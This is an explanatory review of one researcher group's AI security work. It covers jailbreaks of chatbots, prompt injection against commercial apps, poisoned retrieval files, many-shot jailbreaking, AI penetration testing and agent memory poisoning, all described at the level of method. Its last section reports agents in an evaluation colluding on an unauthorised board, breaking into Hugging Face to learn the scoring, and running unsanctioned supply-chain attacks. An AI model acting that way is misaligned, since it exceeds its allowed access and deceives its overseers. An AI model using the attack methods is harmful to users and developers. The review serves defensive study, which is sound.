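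| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 11.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four chatbots, accounts for half of the 21.58% average, which would be 14.2% without it. MasterKey's prompts succeeded about three times as often as the original prompts but only 1.9 times as often as those written by GPT-4, which had no special training for the task.

In a press release, NTU Singapore (2023) said that MasterKey's prompts were "three times more effective than prompts generated by LLMs". That is correct against the average for all three rival models, whose prompts succeeded 7.2% of the time. But Vicuna, which often failed to rewrite the prompts at all, pulls that average down with a rate of 1.4%. The release also describes a model that can keep producing new jailbreaks after developers patch their chatbots, but the experiments did not test this.

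MasterKey's prompts worked on Bard and Bing Chat about one time in seven. Existing prompts had almost never worked on either, and GPT-4's versions did little better. Deng and colleagues believe MasterKey's were the first successful jailbreaks of the two services. In a smaller trial, they translated 20 of the prompts into Chinese and tried them on Ernie, Baidu's chatbot, with a success rate of 6.45%. They kept that trial small partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts.

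All these rates count an attempt as a success if the chatbot answered the prohibited question. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the answer was correct. This hardly matters for abusive or sexual content, because the provider wants to prevent the text itself. Instructions for a crime are only useful if they work, so the rates probably overstate the practical danger for those questions.

The researchers reported their findings to the chatbot providers and withheld their full set of jailbreaks. They also proposed four defences:

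- train models further to refuse harmful instructions
- improve and test the moderation systems around the model, including checks on what users type
- analyse text in context, because keyword filters miss disguised wording
- automate stress testing, so that developers find weaknesses before attackers do

They tested none of the four. Their own work best supports the last, since a developer could use a system like MasterKey for the testing.

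### Instructions mixed with data

Prompt injection targets an application developer's instructions, not the chatbot provider's rules. The developer of a writing assistant, for example, writes a fixed prompt that describes the task and leaves a gap for the customer's text. The application fills the gap and sends everything to the model as a single prompt. The model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from the customer's text, so it may obey an instruction that a customer has slipped into that text.

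Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm boundary, because they process instructions and data as one sequence of words and developers train them to follow instructions written in ordinary language.

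In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested prompt injection on commercial products. Their attacker is an ordinary customer with black-box access, who does not know the developer's prompt or which model the product uses. They first tried published attacks on ten applications and had partial success on only two. Some applications treated customer input as data to analyse, so they analysed injected commands instead of following them. Others accepted only certain formats, or ran through several steps and timed out.

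The researchers then built HouYi, a tool that adapts its attack to each application. They tested it on 36 applications and found 31 vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, a note-taking and workspace service with more than 20 million users at the time.

On all 31 applications, the researchers could make the model do unrelated work, such as writing code, at the developer's expense. On 13, they also got the application to reveal its hidden prompt, which a competitor could use to copy the product. A model may invent such a prompt when asked for it, and an outsider cannot easily tell. Writesonic's developers confirmed that the prompt leaked from their writing assistant was real.

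Liu and colleagues estimate that Parea, a free tool that improves users' prompts, could lose $259.20 a day to abuse. They assume that someone uses the maximum of 90,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) every minute, all day, at $0.002 per thousand. That comes to about $95,000 a year. They also mention losses in the millions of dollars, which would require similar round-the-clock abuse of all 31 applications for most of a year. The leaked prompts and the ten confirmations are better evidence of harm than this estimate.

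The figure of 31 may also be slightly too high. A few of the vulnerable products are general chatbots, where writing code on request is close to normal use, and the researchers had discounted such results in their first trial. Of the five applications that resisted, three used models built for a narrow task rather than general-purpose ones. Another processed the model's output in several stages before showing it to the customer. A developer could copy either design, though the application would usually be less flexible.

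Developers had already proposed simple defences, such as warning the model about the customer's text beforehand, repeating their instructions after it, enclosing it in tags or random characters, or using a second model to check it for attacks. Liu and colleagues tried six such methods and found that HouYi could bypass all of them, although they give no success rates. Most of these methods only add words to the same text, so the model must still distinguish the developer's instructions from the attacker's. The attacker's text may also mislead the second model, which has to read it.

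HouYi has remained in use as a testing tool. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used a modified version of it and replaced its automatic scoring, which was costly and often inaccurate. The scoring problem does not cast doubt on the original finding of 31 vulnerable applications, because the original team checked each result by hand.

### Poisoned documents

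Retrieval-augmented generation gives attackers another way to attack a chatbot, because the model also reads documents that the user did not type. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting customers build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and upload files for them to use. For *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) built four GPTs, each with files on one prohibited topic, and asked them prohibited questions. The attack succeeded 64.3% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with GPT-4. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions directly, the rates were 3.0% and 1.0%.

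The comparison favours the attack because the direct questions contained no jailbreak. The files also already contained prohibited material, so the model was partly repeating what the attacker had supplied. The attacker in this test builds the GPT and controls its instructions, which is much easier than getting a document into someone else's system. OpenAI's limit of 40 queries every three hours kept the trial small, and Deng and colleagues call it preliminary. Still, it suggests that OpenAI checked uploaded files less strictly than users' messages. Deng and colleagues left defences to future work, but an obvious first step is to apply the same checks to retrieved text as to users' messages.

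### Glitch tokens

Some inputs make a language model malfunction even when nobody is attacking it. Before the model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has an embedding for each token in its vocabulary. A glitch token is one that the model cannot handle properly.

Zhang did not co-write the main study of glitch tokens, but several of his regular collaborators did. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a question about a games studio that an OpenAI model answered correctly. When they removed one space from the question, the tokenizer merged the studio's name with the word before it into a single token, and the model started talking about curry.

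The researchers went through the vocabularies of three tokenizers used by seven models, including GPT-4. They asked the models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and labelled it a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517, or 4.3%. The test is strict because language models process text as tokens rather than individual letters, so some may miscount the characters in a token they otherwise handle correctly.

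Testing every token takes a long time. Li and colleagues noticed that the embeddings of glitch tokens tend to lie close together, perhaps because these tokens were so rare in training that their embeddings hardly changed. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links tokens with similar embeddings and repeatedly narrows the search to suspicious clusters. On eight open models, it needed 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than an exhaustive search. Nearly all the tokens it flagged were real glitch tokens, with precision of up to 99.44%, but on average it found only 63.2% of those that existed. It needs access to the model's embeddings, so an outsider cannot run it on a closed commercial model.

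Researchers are still working on repairs. *GlitchPatch* (2026) presents a method that changes how the tokenizer splits the affected text, without changing the model's weights.

### Newer models and longer prompts

All the chatbots in the 2023 and 2024 tests are obsolete, and Bard and Bing Chat no longer exist under those names, so the success rates from those tests are not estimates for the models of late 2026. Newer research describes models that often refuse a harmful question asked on its own but may still answer it at the end of a long, carefully prepared conversation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, reports that many defences require substantial extra computing, either to train the model or each time someone uses it. A provider with millions of users may not want to pay for that on every message.

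Many-shot jailbreaking exploits newer models' ability to read long prompts. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers, then asks the real question. The more examples the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen et al., 2026), with Tianwei Zhang as last author, studies why this happens and proposes a lightweight defence called SafeEnd.

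They looked inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while each processed the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. After one example, the model's internal representation of the question lay among those of other harmful requests, which the model refuses. With each increase it moved further away, and after 16 it lay among the representations of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a brief round of fine-tuning that lasts only for one conversation. They approximate the shift in the representation Z of a question x as

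ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ

where N is the number of examples, Lᵢ is the model's error in predicting the harmful answer in example i, and η is the size of the step. Each example pushes the representation in the direction that training on it would.

SafeEnd tries to push it back. The application adds one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a clear refusal, after the user's message. The total shift is then roughly the sum of the two:

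ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

According to the paper, safety training teaches the model to treat a wide range of harmful requests in much the same way, so a single refusal acts as a strong, focused reminder and can outweigh many harmful examples.

The theory is less rigorous than the paper's language of proof suggests. The first formula averages over the examples, so it does not explain why more examples should cause a larger shift unless the step size also grows. The models also process text in order, so a refusal placed after the question can influence only the answer that follows, not how the model has already processed the question. The defence may still work, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

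Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on two open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against many-shot jailbreaking, a strengthened version of it, and two attacks that work towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation. They report that it substantially reduced attack success rates on both kinds of model and preserved performance on general tasks and long documents. It needs no retraining or access to the model's weights, so a developer who only rents a model can use it. However, SafeEnd uses the same example every time, so attackers who learn the example's wording can practise against it.

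## Generative models and agents, 2023–2026: misuse, testing and protection

Zhang's group has studied how well language models can plan attacks and run the commands. A model that does both can do much of an attacker's work, whereas a jailbroken chatbot provides only text. The group has also studied how to test and protect image generators, training data and groups of agents.

### Language models as penetration testers

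Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. The work is slow and needs expertise, so a model that could do it would help defenders with small budgets, but also criminals. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PentestGPT*, measured how much of the job the chatbots of 2023 could do. Their benchmark has 13 practice machines from two training sites, divided into 182 sub-tasks such as scanning a network or exploiting a single flaw. Human experts carried out the model's instructions, even obviously wrong ones, and reported the results to it. They corrected only small problems, such as commands written for an older version of a tool.

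The models were good at single steps, such as running standard tools, understanding the output and spotting flaws in source code, but they lost track of the whole task. The most common cause of failure was forgetting earlier results, which the researchers recorded 74 times in 195 failed trials. The models also pursued their latest lead until nothing was left to try, and neglected the others. On one machine, the break-in required using two services together, but GPT-4 found a weakness in one and did not connect it with the other.

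PentestGPT divides a penetration test among three sessions of the same model. The planning session keeps a tree of tasks, marked as done, failed or still to do, and picks the next one. A second session turns that task into commands, and a third condenses long outputs. After each result, the planning session updates the tree and checks that only the lowest branches have changed, so that a mistake cannot rewrite the whole plan.

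| System | Machines solved, of 13 | Sub-tasks completed, of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 42 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 50 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 87 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 8 | 138 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 228.6%, but this compares PentestGPT running GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 alone, so much of it comes from the better model. When both used the same model, the gain was 58.6% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5. Another table in the paper lists 95 completed sub-tasks for GPT-4 alone, which would reduce the GPT-4 gain to 45%. The planning session mattered, since PentestGPT completed only 74 sub-tasks without it, fewer than GPT-4 alone. No version solved either of the two hard machines.

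PentestGPT also relied on people to some extent. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) describes a demonstration in which the tool's developer carried out some steps independently, and concludes that human judgement played at least some part in its success. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues later compared PentestGPT with their own, fully automated tool in *APT-Agent* (2026). PentestGPT succeeded in 18.57% of attempts and their tool in 84.29%.

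Zhang co-authored *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up benchmark that uses 12 purpose-built vulnerable systems and scores each stage of an attack separately. Models did worst at choosing the next move and writing the exploit, averaging about 0.25 out of 1. PentestGPT broke in 39% of the time when a person carried out its commands and 31% of the time when automated, while two other, fully autonomous tools succeeded 3% and 6% of the time. Yang and colleagues were still revising the paper in August 2026, but the models they tested range from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, and newer models have since done better.

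In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The strongest models are no longer stopped by losing track of a long attack, the problem that PentestGPT's task tree was meant to solve.

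The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular also found limits to the model's abilities. The model averaged 59% success on complete attack workflows, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class of another test that uses real software and hardware.

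By August 2026, PentestGPT was running coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). Deng and colleagues say they promote ethical guidelines and have added monitoring to detect misuse. These measures offer limited protection because the program is open source, so a criminal can download the code and remove the monitoring.

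### Puzzles that keep out programs

Many websites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Newer ones require some reasoning about a picture, and multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text, often fail to solve these in a single step. *Oedipus* (2024), which Deng, Zhang and others presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in 2025, divides the puzzle into easier steps. A language model writes the steps in a small special-purpose language, software returns any syntax errors for correction, and a multimodal model carries out the steps. The average success rate was 63.5%.

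A bot that fails can usually request another puzzle, so even a much lower success rate would be enough for many attackers. Websites therefore need other protection, such as limits on repeated attempts and checks on what an account does after it gets in.

### Unsafe pictures from harmless prompts

Most safety tests of image generators use hostile prompts, but an ordinary user can also get a violent or sexual picture without asking for one. ART, which Guanlin Li, Kangjie Chen, Zhang and two colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, searches for such cases automatically. A language model writes a prompt, and the generator produces a picture from it. A vision-language model then compares the picture with the prompt and suggests a change, which the language model uses to write the next prompt. Separate classifiers check the prompt and the picture, and a case counts only if the prompt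 is safe and the picture is not. The researchers found such cases in popular open-source generators.

ART's results depend on both classifiers. If the picture classifier is too strict, it will label an innocent beach scene unsafe. If the text classifier misses a suggestive phrase, ART will count the picture as the generator's failure even though the user in effect requested it. A developer should have people check a sample of the cases before using them to compare generators or retrain one.

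SafeGuider, presented at CCS in 2025 by Peigui Qi, Zhang and others, protects an image generator while people use it. The generator first converts the prompt into embeddings, and the one at the end of the prompt summarises the whole text. The researchers noticed that this embedding differs between harmless and adversarial prompts, even when the adversarial wording looks innocent. SafeGuider uses a small classifier to detect the difference. If the classifier flags a prompt, a search algorithm removes the parts that make the embedding unsafe while preserving as much of the remaining meaning as it can, and the generator makes an image from the result. Across the attacks they tried, the highest success rate was 5.48%.

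This also makes false alarms less harmful. A filter that refuses a medical illustrator's harmless prompt gives her no picture, while SafeGuider still produces one, though perhaps without the detail she needed. The service should tell her it changed her request. SafeGuider would probably miss many cases that ART finds, because it examines the prompt and those prompts are harmless. A generator that produces unsafe pictures from safe text also needs a check on the finished picture.

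### Was this book in the training data?

Authors and publishers often suspect that a company has trained a model on their books, but few companies publish a full list of their training data. Digger, a 2024 framework by Haodong Li, Deng, Zhang and others, estimates how likely it is that a model was trained on a particular passage. It uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next words. Further training on a new passage usually lowers the loss sharply, but the loss falls less if the passage was already in the training data. Digger compares the drop with those for passages whose history is known and converts the comparison into a confidence score.

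The researchers tested Digger in simulations, where they controlled the training data and so knew which texts the model had been trained on. In a real dispute, a famous passage may cause a false alarm if the model was trained on reviews, essays and collections of quotations that include it, but not on the book itself. Predictable prose can also produce a small drop in loss.

Even a low error rate can matter when a publisher tests many books. Suppose a company used 50 of a publisher's 1,000 books, and a test detects all 50 but wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 48 of the 98 flagged books would then be errors. A high score is a good reason to demand the company's records but weak proof by itself. The method also requires training the model further, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model without the company's cooperation.

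### A cure that spreads between agents

When several agents work together, an attack on one can reach the others. Earlier research had shown that a single doctored picture could spread through a group of agents that store pictures in memory and share them in conversation. An agent retrieves the picture, behaves harmfully and passes it to the next agent it talks to, which does the same.

Yutong Wu, Zhang and others presented Cowpox, a defence against this kind of spread, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Some agents in the group run Cowpox and check the others' outputs. When they detect an infection, they create a "cure", a sample designed so that agents retrieve it from memory instead of the harmful picture. The cure spreads the same way as the infection, helping infected agents recover and protecting others before they encounter the harmful picture.

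A standard equation from epidemiology explains why a few defended agents can protect many. If I is the infected share of the group, β the rate at which infected agents pass the attack on and γ the rate at which they recover, then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

The outbreak dies out if γ is greater than β. Without a defence, agents rarely recover, so even a slow infection eventually reaches nearly all of them. Cowpox raises γ and also makes some agents immune, which leaves fewer to infect. The defence can work even if the attack reaches some agents first, but it has to recognise the infection. An attack that changes agents' behaviour only slightly could spread widely before any of them makes a cure.

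### Leaking documents and planted memories

Retrieval-augmented generation can expose the documents a chatbot draws on. *LeakDojo* (2026), by Maosen Zhang, Dong and colleagues including Tianwei Zhang, compares six known attacks on 14 models. The attacker has black-box access, can guess the general topic of the documents, and tries to copy as many different passages as possible in 200 queries.

The results varied enormously. One attack on a collection of company emails obtained 88.3% of the most it could have extracted in 200 queries when the chatbot used Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. The share leaked is roughly the product of two quantities:

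leakage ≈ (variety of passages retrieved) × (share of queries that make the model reveal them)

For Gemini these were 88.4% and 100%, and for DeepSeek 75.4% and 12.0%. Both systems found many passages, but DeepSeek seldom repeated them. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more (correlation 0.578), so upgrading the model may make the leak worse.

In one test, a second model that screened incoming queries cut leakage from every existing attack to 2% or less. The researchers then disguised their requests as ordinary tasks, and leakage rose to as much as 59.6%. Adding a check that blocks answers too similar to the retrieved text reduced the highest leakage to 30.0%. This check would also block some honest customers, such as one who asks for the exact wording of a refund policy.

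*MemMorph*, by Xuanye Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, including Tianwei Zhang (2026), describes an attack on agents that keep a long-term memory. The attacker can add three false records to a memory that holds 300 genuine ones, but cannot change the agent's model, instructions or tools. The false records are meant to make the agent choose a legitimate but dangerous tool, such as one that shuts down a server when the agent should first read the logs. Across ten models and three benchmarks, the attack succeeded in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks. With the best of three defences, a separate language model that audits the memory, the success rate was still 54.9%.

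These figures come from tests in which the attacker knows exactly how the agent processes its memories, and they cover single decisions rather than long tasks. In most of the tests, the attacker also wrote directly to the memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call the attacker models in two earlier studies "impractical" because they require access to the memory or to the agent itself, which would normally mean having the user's credentials. Their criticism does not mention MemMorph, but it applies there too. In the other MemMorph tests, the attacker talked to the agent as a user, a method borrowed from one of the studies they criticise. Assuming this kind of access is more reasonable for a public helpdesk agent that keeps one memory for all its customers.

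The danger remains under more realistic assumptions. Torres and colleagues sent poisoned emails to agents that read their users' inboxes. The agents stored the false information about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) let the attacker alter only one tool result, and all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Torres and colleagues made their own attack much less successful by restricting what the agent may save and screening each memory before use.

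### Zhang's own views

Zhang says little in his own name about how companies should secure AI. On his homepage he describes a broad interest in "trustworthy, efficient and intelligent systems". His group says it aims to find and classify the weaknesses of generative models, test and reduce the risks, and detect and trace misuse, using general methods that cover text, pictures, video and sound. He takes no position on catastrophic risk, a pause in AI development or regulation, either on his homepage or in his description of the group's research.

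More specific advice appears in papers Tianwei Zhang co-wrote, though none of it is a personal statement by him. Xuanye Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each of an agent's memories came from and checking whether memories agree with one another. MasterKey recommends layered checks and automated stress tests. In their work on code models, Tianwei Zhang and his co-authors recommend digitally signed weights. NTU's press release on MasterKey quotes his colleagues Liu Yang and Deng Gelei rather than him.

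### When the agents break the rules

Most of these studies assume a hostile outsider who sends a prompt, plants a record or poisons a file. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation themselves broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was not involved, but the AI Security Institute found in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

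Defences that look for hostile input would do little in such a case. SafeGuider and the query screen in LeakDojo both examine what a user sends, but here the agents received a legitimate task and broke the rules while carrying it out. Cowpox is more relevant because some of its agents watch the others. But its cure replaces one harmful sample in memory, and there might be no such sample if hundreds of agents had each decided to join an attack. The defended agents could also join the attack.

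Records of where memories came from could still show investigators which agent wrote an instruction and which others read it, provided that the agents cannot edit the records. Signed weights and software would make it harder for an agent to pass off a tampered file as genuine, as long as it cannot reach the signing key. A company can also use penetration testing to find holes in its own test environment before its agents do. If it uses an AI agent for this testing, it has to contain that agent as well.

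Zhang's oldest work may fit this problem best. His cloud research with Ruby Lee assumed that any program on a shared machine could be spying on the others. A company can make the same assumption about its own agents and give them separate machines, few permissions and only the network access their task requires. Isolating agents is harder than isolating ordinary programs, because GPT-6.2 Astra can find ways through a network that the network's designers did not know about.
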